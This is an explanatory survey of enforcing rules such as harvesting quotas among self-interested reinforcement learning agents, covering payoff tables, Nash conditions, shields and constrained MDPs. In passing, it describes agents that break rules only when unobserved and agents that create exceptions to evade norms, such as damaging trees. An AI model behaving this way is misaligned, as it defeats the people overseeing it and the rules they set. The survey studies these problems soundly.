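# Regulation Enforcement Among Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents

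## Learning agents, games and the incentive to break a rule

Regulation enforcement is the problem of getting artificial learning agents that each pursue their own reward to follow a rule that some of them would gain from breaking. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They were motivated by the harvesting of resources that grow back, such as forests and fisheries. Countries already sign treaties to limit the catch, and Sun and colleagues expect robots to do much of the harvesting in future. A robot trained only to bring in as much as it can has no incentive to stop at a quota, and in the setting they consider, no authority can reprogram or punish it.

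The problem draws on reinforcement learning and game theory. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Rewards and returns

A single robot, the agent in this example, harvests apples on a grid. At each time step the world is in a state. The state includes everything that affects what happens next, which here means where the robot is, where the apples are, and which trees still bear fruit. The robot normally sees only part of the state, called its observation. It picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and it may be random, with a probability for each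 action. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, each agent saw the 5 by 5 squares around it, along with other facts such as the positions of the other agents and the apples, and chose from 33 actions.

Training aims to maximize the return, the total reward an agent collects over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward arriving *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses γ = 0.99 by default in its experiments. At that value, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

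In Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Agents with a higher γ, which give more weight to future rewards, learned to fire more readily. This is probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself.

### Several learners in one environment

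The standard mathematics for a single learner, the Markov decision process, leaves no proper place for a second one. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), objected that other agents can enter it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed to use Markov games instead, also known as stochastic games, which game theorists had already studied. An *n*-player partially observable Markov game consists of:

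- a set of states;
- an observation function, which determines what each player perceives in each state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the actions of all players;
- a reward function for each player, which also depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

All players act at once, the state changes, and each receives its own reward. Write π<sub>*i*</sub> for the policy of player *i* and $\vec{\pi}$ for the full list of policies. The expected return of player *i* from the starting state $s_0$ is then

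$$V_i^{\vec{\pi}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that player *i* receives at step *t*. The superscript marks the difference from the single-agent case: what player *i* collects depends on the whole list of policies, and player *i* controls only one entry in it.

Littman considered only two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and he acknowledged that this makes it impossible to study cooperation. Harvesting from a common stock is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not equal the others' loss. Apples left on the tree to regrow can benefit everybody.

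Most of the experiments on rule-breaking use independent learners, which learn from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment. The agents of Sun and colleagues and of Leibo and colleagues both work this way, using a neural network to estimate the return from each available action. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This method, Q-learning, finds the correct values for a single agent in a fixed environment if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls slowly enough. With several learners the environment is no longer fixed, because each agent's improvement changes the conditions under which the others learn. Littman called training two such learners simultaneously mathematically unjustified, though he noted that it sometimes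 works very well.

Independent learners can deplete a shared resource they all depend on. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained them in a game called Commons Harvest. Apples in the game regrow faster the more of them remain in a patch, and a patch picked bare never recovers. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven learned to strip it, and every agent ended up with less. Willis and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that an agent keeps the whole benefit of each apple it harvests but shares the loss from slower regrowth with the others, so its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) likewise describes greedy behaviour as a frequent result of independent learning unless somebody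 modifies the rewards or incentives.

Reward shaping means training an agent on an altered reward, typically the environment's own reward plus an extra term. It was originally meant to speed up learning where rewards are rare. Sun and colleagues instead use it to change what an agent pursues, though they still measure the agent's return in apples.

### Best responses and equilibria

A normal-form game leaves out the time steps. It has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each strategy profile (a combination of one strategy per player). A two-player game can be written as a table.

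Bowling and Veloso (2000) use matching pennies in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to show why nobody can solve such a game for one player alone. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Player 1's best choice therefore depends on what player 2 shows. Game theorists call a strategy a best response if it gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. A strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a strictly higher payoff than every alternative whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to guess what they will choose.

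A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, with $f_i$ for the payoff of player *i* and $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everybody else, the profile $x^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$f_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge f_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*)$$

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy $x_i$. If each player would lose by each possible change (a strict inequality throughout), the equilibrium is strict. If some player has an alternative that pays exactly as much, it is weak. This matters for rules, because at a weak equilibrium an agent can stop complying at no cost to itself.

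Every normal-form game with finitely many strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, and many have several. Sun and colleagues begin with a game with several equilibria, the driving game, in which two cars approach each other and each keeps to the left or to the right. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
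|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is a strict equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, because a driver who switches alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. Each driver tossing a fair coin is a weak equilibrium. Against a coin-tosser, left and right both give an average payoff of 0.5, so neither driver gains or loses by switching. The payoffs don't favour left over right, so a rule helps drivers coordinate on one side. Once everyone expects everyone else to keep left, a driver who breaks the rule lowers their own payoff and that of the driver they meet. Drivers who care about their payoffs will therefore follow the rule without enforcement.

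### The quota game

A quota is a different kind of rule. Suppose that two harvesters share a stock and that a regulation, a rule which both are expected to follow and are able to break, limits what each may take. Each either complies or violates, with these payoffs:

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Violate** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other harvester complies, a harvester gets 5 by violating and 3 by complying. If the other violates, it gets 2 by violating and 1 by complying. Violation is therefore strictly dominant for both harvesters, and mutual violation is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict. Each harvester gets 2 in this equilibrium. Both would get 3 if they complied, but mutual compliance is not an equilibrium because either could then get 5 by violating alone.

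The combined payoff falls only when both harvesters break the rule. A lone violation moves 2 units from the complier to the violator and leaves the total at 6. The complier's best response is then to break the rule too, which gains it 1 unit but takes 3 from the other harvester, so the total falls to 4.

These payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of such conflicts: the temptation to exploit a complier (5) exceeds the reward for mutual compliance (3), which exceeds the payoff of mutual violation (2), which exceeds what an exploited complier gets (1). Leibo and colleagues separate two motives in games of this kind. Greed is the gain from exploiting a complier, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the gain from not being the one exploited, here 2 − 1 = 1. Both push towards violation in the quota game, so an assurance that the other side will comply removes the fear and leaves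 the greed untouched. (Leibo and colleagues also require that mutual compliance pay more in total than one-sided exploitation. The quota game only ties on this point, at 6 against 6, which has no bearing on either harvester's incentive to violate.)

The same pattern occurs outside harvesting. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars from competing companies. Each company wants its own passengers to arrive as quickly as possible, but poor coordination causes congestion that slows everybody down.

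### From policies to a payoff table

A harvesting robot makes thousands of small moves, and whether it keeps to the quota depends on its whole policy. We can therefore treat an entire policy as one strategy. Once every agent in a Markov game has a fixed policy, the formula for $V_i^{\vec{\pi}}(s_0)$ gives each agent's return. If two agents can each follow a complying policy $\pi^C$ or a violating policy $\pi^D$, the four combinations give four pairs of returns, which fill a table like the one above. For example, a violator's payoff against a complier is $V_1^{(\pi^D, \pi^C)}(s_0)$.

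In all but the simplest games, researchers cannot calculate these returns by hand, so they simulate agents playing the game repeatedly and average the results. An empirical game is a payoff table estimated this way for a few chosen strategies.

Leibo and colleagues did this for Gathering. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful and a hit removed the rival only briefly, which produced peaceful policies. They trained others where apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time, which produced aggressive policies. They then repeatedly drew pairs of policies, had each pair play an episode, and entered the returns in the matching cell until the averages settled. Most of the tables that showed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. The fear arose because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful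 agent facing an aggressive one never gets any.

Such a payoff table does not show how hard each behaviour is to learn. Leibo and colleagues also studied Wolfpack, a game in which two agents hunt a prey and earn more by catching it together. Like Gathering, it produced prisoner's dilemmas under some settings, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour, which is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting as a pair in Wolfpack.

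Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, add that the simulator may be only an approximation, that the payoffs are noisy estimates, and that the table normally covers a small part of the agents' possible strategies. The last limitation is probably the most serious for rules. Compliance can earn more than the other policy in a table of two and still earn less than a third policy that nobody simulated, such as obeying the quota until shortly before the episode ends.

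Sun and colleagues estimated a payoff table for their own harvesting game, with ten agents, eight of which always complied. Without enforcement, the other two collected 728.1 apples each when both complied and 844.2 each when both violated. When only one violated, it collected 935.0 and the other 677.4. Violation is dominant here, as in the quota game. But a rule that binds both harvesters leaves each of them better off in the quota game, whereas here each collects about 116 fewer apples than if both violated. Sun and colleagues justify the rule by sustainability, which they say violators sacrifice for a short-term gain, but that loss does not appear in the apples counted over an episode of 1,000 steps.

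## What counts as a regulation, compliance and enforcement

Sun and colleagues define regulation enforcement without reference to what a rule is for. They first divide each agent's possible policies into a compliant set, Π<sup>*C*</sup>, whose policies follow every regulation, and a violating set, Π<sup>*D*</sup>, whose policies break at least one. An agent with a violating policy is a violator, which they call "Defective".

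They also assume that at least M% of the agents comply from the start, with M = 80 in their experiments. The problem exists if at least one agent could raise its return by violating the regulation while the others behave as before. The goal is a situation in which no agent could gain this way, and enforcement is whatever brings that situation about.

### The definition in two forms

Sun and colleagues state the problem both for returns in a Markov game and for payoffs in a normal-form game with two strategies per player. The two versions match symbol by symbol:

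| | Markov game | Two-strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent *i* complies** | $\pi_i^C$, a policy from $\Pi^C$ | $C_i$ |
| **Agent *i* violates** | $\pi_i^D$, a policy from $\Pi^D$ | $D_i$ |
| **What the others do** | $\vec{\pi}_{-i}$, their policies | $x_{-i}$, their strategies |
| **What agent *i* gets** | $V_i(s_0)$, its expected return | $f_i$, its payoff |
| **The problem** | $\exists i:\ V_i^{(\pi_i^C, \vec{\pi}_{-i})}(s_0) < V_i^{(\pi_i^D, \vec{\pi}_{-i})}(s_0)$ | $\exists i:\ f_i(C_i, x_{-i}) < f_i(D_i, x_{-i})$ |
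| **The goal** | $\forall i:\ V_i^{(\pi_i^C, \vec{\pi}_{-i})}(s_0) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i^D, \vec{\pi}_{-i})}(s_0)$ | $\forall i:\ f_i(C_i, x_{-i}) \ge f_i(D_i, x_{-i})$ |

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". If the others' behaviour stays fixed, the goal is exactly the negation of the problem.

In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, five equally capable agents harvest apples under a rule that nobody may take more than three at a time. When all five complied, they collected 984.7 apples each on average. When one of them took up to five at a time, it collected 1,063.3. Violating the rule gained that agent 78.6 apples, so the problem inequality holds. Enforcement succeeds if it eliminates this gain, and the definition allows it to do so by either reducing the reward for violation or increasing the reward for compliance.

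The Markov game has a set of compliant policies and a set of violating ones, while the other game has one strategy of each kind, so the two columns are not quite interchangeable. A self-interested agent would care whether the best compliant policy yields at least as high a return as the best violating one. The two-strategy game may include neither of those policies.

Both versions apply the label to a policy rather than to an agent's behavior in a particular episode. Suppose a policy has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the quota at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it does so at least once in about 63% of episodes, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63. In the remaining 37%, the agent never exceeds the quota, although its policy is in the violating set.

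*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) instead classifies an agent's recorded behaviour as compliant or not. The agents are language models that market products on social media, compete as chatbot services or fish in a shared lake, and their prompts state the norms in plain language. A function takes the transcript of an agent's behaviour and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In practice, another language model judges the last three rounds. This is closer to what an observer can check, but an agent with a risky policy counts as compliant as long as its behaviour happens not to violate a norm.

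### Constraints, conventions, norms and rewards

Sun and colleagues use "regulation" to cover both explicit laws, such as traffic rules, and implicit social norms, such as waiting in line to pay in a shop. This broad usage overlaps with several related ideas.

A regulation is a rule that agents can break, unlike a constraint, which removes the option. A shut ticket gate is a constraint because it keeps people without tickets off the platform. If the platform is open and inspectors check tickets, people can still travel without paying, so the requirement to buy a ticket is a regulation. Researchers on multi-agent systems use the term regimentation for changing the environment or the available actions so that a violation cannot occur, such as by installing a gate. A designer can also write a limit into the learning problem, as in a constrained Markov decision process, but this only helps with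 agents whose designers want them to comply.

A convention is a regularity that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on the right in the United States. This is also the main example in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) takes an older example from David Hume, in which two men in a rowing boat must row in time to move at all, and do so without any explicit agreement. Neither would gain by rowing out of time, so nobody needs to enforce the rhythm. The highway code contains some rules like this and others that need enforcement. A driver normally has no reason to drive on the wrong side of the road, but a driver in a hurry may well gain by running a red light.

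Social norms often conflict with self-interest. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri uses the term for informal rules, such as those that require people to cooperate or act fairly even when they would benefit from doing otherwise. On her account, a norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and expect enough others to follow it. Their willingness to follow it depends on these expectations. Someone who queues because others do is following a norm in this sense, and may push forward once the others stop queuing. Any sanctions are informal and range from gossip to ostracism.

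Sun and colleagues' definition of a regulation does not require such beliefs, because the compliant set contains the same policies however many agents follow the rule. The two accounts agree more closely on what happens when a rule has little support. Bicchieri argues that a norm turns a game with conflicting interests into a coordination game, but that people return to playing the original game selfishly if they stop expecting others to comply. Sun and colleagues likewise expect that if too few agents agree to a regulation, all of them will eventually violate it.

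Finally, rewards do not specify what is allowed. Suppose a harvester earns 3 units for an apple above the quota and loses 2 units as a sanction for breaking the rule. Taking the apple leaves it 1 unit ahead, so it has acted correctly by the standard of its reward, but it has still broken the regulation. An agent that treats a sanction only as lost reward will comply only when the sanction is large enough to outweigh the gain.

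Sun and colleagues believe they were the first to introduce regulation enforcement as a task, but the general question is older. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre had already considered how to ensure that agents comply with the norms a system's designer specifies, using a formal game-theoretic framework to compare regimentation with enforcement. Sun and colleagues' version is new mostly in its setting, where the agents learn from experience and no designer is in charge of all of them.

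### Rules about behaviour and rules about reward functions

A regulation can govern what an agent does or what it is trying to achieve. A rule to stop at red lights is of the first kind, since it permits only policies that stop whenever the light is red, and so is a harvesting quota. As an example of the second kind, Sun and colleagues require every agent to optimise a diminishing reward, under which further apples lose their value to an agent that has just collected several. This is meant to keep strong harvesters from starving weak ones. They also mention self-driving cars with a "comity function", presumably a built-in consideration for other road users.

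A regulation on reward functions fits the definition badly because the definition sorts policies, and two different reward functions can lead to the same policy. For instance, doubling every reward does not change the ranking of policies.

Under the diminishing reward in the experiment, an apple counted as usual if the agent had collected no more than two in the previous three steps. Above that limit, the agent received −1 instead. A robot in a sparse corner of an orchard, where it can never find more than one apple in ten steps, would never exceed the limit. It would receive the same reward at every step whether its designer installed the diminishing reward or the ordinary one, and with the same training it would learn the same policy. Is the robot with the ordinary reward a violator?

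On a literal reading, the robot breaks the rule because it doesn't have the required reward function. Compliance then depends on the robot's internals, which other agents cannot inspect. Two robots with identical policies but different reward functions could also fall into different sets, which makes no sense if the sets contain policies. Alternatively, the rule can be defined in terms of behaviour, so that a policy complies if an agent optimising the required reward could have learned it. The robot in the sparse corner then complies, whatever reward function its designer gave it.

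For enforcement, the translation seems the better choice. Robots that behave identically in the same circumstances earn identical returns, so the robot with the ordinary reward gains nothing by its supposed violation, and the goal inequality holds with equality. Sun and colleagues' method also has to work from behaviour. Their detector is a rule or trained classifier that labels an agent compliant or violating based on the rewards it has collected and, if needed, its actions.

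But the translation loses information about the robots' rewards. If both robots move to a rich part of the orchard and continue to learn there, the one with the ordinary reward will probably strip the trees while the other holds back. Its record was clean only because it had never had the opportunity to do so. Checking its reward function, if that had been possible, would have revealed the difference in advance. Conversely, an agent with the required reward may train badly and harvest greedily by mistake, leaving its neighbours short even though its designer followed the rule.

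### What "comply or violate" leaves out

Two categories give only a coarse distinction, even for rules about behaviour. In the quota experiment, an agent counts as a violator if it has ever taken more than three apples at a time, so an agent that once took four gets the same label as one that takes five whenever it can.

Leibo and colleagues had used the same pair of sets for cooperation and defection, but noted that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. They chose a measure, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and set two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold is cooperative, one above the upper threshold is defecting, and one in between is neither. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead gives each agent a number between 0 and 1 for its cooperation with each of the others. These numbers can describe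 an agent that treats one neighbour fairly and exploits another, but ten agents need 90 of them, compared with ten labels.

If the other agents respond only to a label that doesn't record how serious a violation is, a robot that has already taken a fourth apple faces no further penalty from them for taking a fifth. An intermediate score doesn't necessarily solve this. Ye and Steinhardt's judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1, but 0.5 means that the judge is uncertain, not that the offence is minor, and only a score of 1 counts as a violation in their results.

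The label also doesn't show why an agent broke the rule. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues) defines disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguishes four types: direct violation, justified exception, civil disobedience and trolling. A self-driving ambulance that runs a red light would presumably be a justified exception. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, it is a violator unless the regulation exempts ambulances.

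Some agents may break a rule only when nobody is watching. Bicchieri notes that people sometimes pay lip service to a norm in public and deviate from it in private. A policy can do the same by keeping to the quota only when another agent is in view. Such a policy belongs to the violating set, so the Markov-game version covers it. The two-strategy version leaves it out if the violating strategy stands for open violation. Suppose that, under some form of enforcement, a harvester among compliers gets 3 by complying, 2 by violating openly and 4 by violating only when unobserved. Complying is the harvester's best choice if the table includes only the first two strategies, but not if it includes all three.

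The inequalities also cover only one agent changing its behaviour at a time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a game where this limit matters. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases everyone gets nothing. If 0 stands for compliance, a player who breaks the rule alone drops from 1 to nothing, so the goal inequality holds when all comply. But any two players can double their payoffs by breaking the rule together. Halpern calls an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating.

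He separates this from *t*-immunity, which holds if the players who stick to their strategies are no worse off when up to *t* others deviate. In another of his examples, each agent in a bargaining group gets 2 if all of them stay. If some leave, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single departure harms everyone who stays. Similarly, every agent may prefer to comply with a regulation, but one malfunctioning agent can still do great damage to the rest. In Sun and colleagues' ten-agent game without enforcement, a complier lost about 51 apples from a single violation. The definition sets no limit on such losses, and a general limit would be hard to add because equilibria with more resilience or immunity than an ordinary Nash equilibrium do not exist in every game.

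### The Nash condition and the compliant share

When everybody else complies, the goal in the two-strategy game becomes

$$f_i(C_i, C_{-i}) \ge f_i(D_i, C_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $C_{-i}$ means that all the others comply. This is the Nash condition for the profile in which everyone complies, with violation as the only alternative. A tie is enough to satisfy it, so the goal allows a weak equilibrium.

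Sun and colleagues apply their condition to any strategy profile in which at least M% of strategies are compliant. But each inequality compares two profiles, one in which agent *i* complies and one in which it violates. The second profile has one fewer complier, and they do not specify whether both profiles must reach M%.

With five agents and M = 80%, at least four agents must comply. This can mean two things:

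- **Both profiles need four compliers.** Four agents must still be complying after agent *i* has switched to violation, so all the others comply. The only case to check is a lone violation, which is the Nash condition above.
- **Only the profile in which agent *i* complies needs four compliers.** One of the other agents may then already be violating. Agent *i* must do at least as well by complying in two cases: when the other four all comply, and when three comply and one violates.

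*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) captures the difference with the *k*-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy remains a best response even if up to *k* of the other players, whichever they are, act arbitrarily. When *k* = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *k* = *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of players, each player's strategy is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. For the five agents, requiring four compliers in both profiles gives *k* = 0, and requiring them only in the complying profile gives *k* = 1.

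A single faulty agent can cause compliance to collapse. Suppose violation brings a harvester 3.5 extra apples and each complying agent can make every violator lose 1 apple. A lone violator faces four compliers, loses 4 apples and ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had complied, so the condition for *k* = 0 holds. If one agent violates anyway because of a fault, the next agent to consider violating faces only three compliers, loses 3 apples and gains 0.5 overall. If it does violate, a third agent would gain 1.5 by joining in, and so on until nobody complies. Checking the condition for *k* = 1, which fails here, would have revealed this risk in advance.

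The weaker requirement has some merit because Sun and colleagues assume that the majority complies, and they built the majority to comply in their simulations. The one remaining agent out of five always faces four compliers, so only the *k* = 0 case matters for its decision. However, their goal covers every agent, including the four assumed to comply already. The weaker requirement can also hold vacuously in very small groups. With four agents, 80% rounds up to all four, so no profile with a violator qualifies and there is nothing to compare.

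In larger groups, the two readings always differ by one in how many other violators they allow. With ten agents, at least eight must comply. An agent choosing whether to comply may then face at most one other violator if both profiles must reach 80%, and at most two if only the complying profile must. Sun and colleagues' payoff table for ten agents fixes eight as compliant and varies the other two, so it covers the case of one other violator but not two.

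### Four conditions for a solution

Eliaz studies a planner who designs the game and wants good outcomes despite a faulty minority. Regulation enforcement has no such planner, and no central authority that can control the agents. If an authority could set the payoffs instead, it could simply fine violators, so the restriction has to extend to the environment as well. A proposed solution addresses the problem only if it works under four conditions:

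1. **Agents' internals are out of reach.** Nobody can inspect or rewrite the policy or the reward function of an agent that might violate.
2. **No authority controls the environment or the payoffs.** Any pressure on violators has to come from what the other agents do within the existing game.
3. **Violation is possible.** The actions that break the rule remain available.
4. **Somebody gains by it.** Without enforcement, at least one agent gets a higher return by violating.

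The ticket gate fails the third condition, and the choice of a side of the road normally fails the fourth. Ye and Steinhardt's system fails the second because agents report one another but the platform carries out the penalty. It removes an agent, whose rewards are zero from then on. That may well be the right approach for a company that runs a platform, but it does not help fishing fleets on the high seas if nobody can remove a boat.

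Sun and colleagues' own approach, in which compliant agents boycott violators, meets the first condition only in a limited sense. It does not alter the violators' internals, but it relies on a majority of agents whose designers gave them the required reward functions.

A regulation need not be good for the group under this definition. For example, the members of a cartel may agree not to undercut each other's prices. They expect one another to comply, each could gain by cutting its price, and no court will enforce the agreement. The cartel's rule fits the definition as well as a fishing quota does, and a method that enforces whatever the majority supports would enforce it at the customers' expense. Bicchieri observes that many human norms are not socially beneficial and are difficult to eliminate once established, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* adds that many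 are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

Like the regulation in the ten-agent payoff table, those in Sun and colleagues' other experiments don't clearly benefit their groups, at least in apples. In the quota experiment, the five agents together collected about 4,924 apples when all complied and 4,967 when one violated. A tree in that game dies if it loses too many apples, but a new one then appears elsewhere, so over-harvesting doesn't necessarily reduce the stock permanently. In the experiment with the diminishing reward, a strong agent shared the orchard with weaker ones. When it broke the rule, its return rose from 887.2 to 1,110.0, while the weaker agents' average return fell from 796.2 to 795.5. Compliance therefore lowered the strong agent's return by about 223 apples and raised the weaker agents' average by less than one.

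A fifth condition could require the regulation to benefit the group, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as a benefit and how to weigh the strong agent's loss against the weaker agents' gain. Sun and colleagues avoid that question by taking the regulation as given. This is a reasonable way to isolate the problem of incentives, but a successful enforcement method is then only as good as the rule the majority happens to hold.

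## Making violation impossible or unwanted

Designers can prevent a tempting violation by removing the option or by building agents that do not prefer it. Both approaches can work well where someone controls the agents or their environment, but the four conditions describe a setting where no one does.

### Removing the option

With regimentation, each harvesting robot could have a basket that held only three apples, making it impossible to exceed the quota. Nobody would have to monitor the robots or work out how large a sanction would deter them, and a badly trained robot would keep to the quota as reliably as a well-trained one.

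Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to software agents that a system's operator did not build, such as trading algorithms on a stock market. They add a component called the governance, which has its own objective, such as stable prices. At each time step, it takes in the state and each agent's observation, and returns a set of allowed actions for that agent to choose from. It learns what to forbid by reinforcement learning, so it can adapt if the agents find a way around its current restrictions. In experiments, it served the system's objective better than leaving the agents alone or dictating every action. It also usually left them several allowed actions, although it had not been instructed to preserve their freedom.

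This approach has an advantage over sanctions. A fine deters an agent only if the agent values the money enough, and an operator who can't look inside the agents doesn't know how much they value it. Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, adds that steering agents through rewards assumes that rewards are comparable between agents and that the operator has unlimited means to pay them. He claims that restrictions avoid these problems, and he reports that they significantly raised the agents' total welfare compared with no restrictions.

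His main illustration is Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute per 100 cars. The drivers split evenly, and everyone arrives in 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an instant shortcut opens that lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. All 4,000 take it, and the trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by going back to a wide road, because that trip would take 85 minutes. Closing the shortcut saves every driver 15 minutes. A rule that asked drivers to avoid the shortcut would be hard to sustain, since a lone violator would arrive in about 40 minutes while everyone else took 65.

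Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the governance needs physical control over the system, and they assume that agents never choose a forbidden action. That assumption is reasonable on a digital platform, where agents act by sending messages that the operator can reject. But the approach fails the second and third conditions for regulation enforcement, because an authority controls the environment and agents can no longer violate the rules.

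*Achieving Emergent Governance in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Pernpeintner, 2020), a doctoral research plan without results, proposes leaving agents all their options and influencing them by changing the environment. A governing player would see what the others do in each time step before choosing its own action. Agents could still commit violations, but the governing player is still an authority with powers that ordinary agents lack.

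### Shields and constraints

A shield is a program that stops a learning agent from taking actions that would break a specification. Designers write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never take from the same tree twice within ten steps". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to construct a shield automatically from the specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield only needs to monitor the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works with any learning algorithm. In all scenarios tested, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

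That result probably doesn't hold for a quota. A shield can speed up learning by ruling out mistakes, but it can't raise the highest achievable return. If the forbidden actions are profitable, as the fourth condition requires, the shield lowers it.

A shield also needs a model of which actions are unsafe. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax this requirement by allowing a range for each transition probability and judging safety by the worst case. Suppose shaking a branch has a 1% to 5% chance of bringing down too many apples, and the rule allows at most a 3% chance. The shield uses the worst case, 5%, and blocks the action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, within such a model, their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

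The constrained Markov decision process writes the limit into the learning problem itself. As well as a reward *r*, each action has a cost *c*, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected cost below a bound *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

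If each apple above the quota counts as 1 toward the limit *d*, then *d* = 0 forbids violations altogether. A positive *d* limits only the average, so, ignoring discounting, *d* = 2 allows a robot to take two extra apples in every episode, or none in nine episodes and twenty in the tenth.

The formula describes a designer's commitment about its own agent. A rival designer who cares only about return can remove the constraint and has good reason to. If the other agents behave as before, the constraint can't raise an agent's best return, because it only rules out policies that violate the bound. It lowers that return whenever the best policy breaks the rule, which is when enforcement is needed.

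### Removing the wish

Designers can change agents' goals instead of limiting their actions. An older line of research uses agents with explicit beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions, which are the plans they have committed to. A norm-aware agent of this kind also considers norms when choosing plans. It may drop a plan to pick a fourth apple because the plan conflicts with the quota, or it may decide that an emergency matters more than the quota.

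This flexibility is useful because norms have exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines a reinforcement learner with advisors that weigh arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. But exceptions also let the agent learn to game its norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In some of his test scenarios, the agent can itself create the exception that cancels a norm. For instance, if the quota doesn't apply to damaged trees, a robot might learn to damage trees.

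Other designers give agents a concern for how the rest of the group is doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, start from a utility function by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If $r_i$ is the payoff of agent *i* in a group of *N*, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

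The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, like envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, like guilt. If β = 1 and α = 0 in the two-player quota game, a harvester that violates while the other complies gets 5 and the other gets 1, so the violator's utility is 5 − 4 = 1. Complying would give it 3, so it complies.

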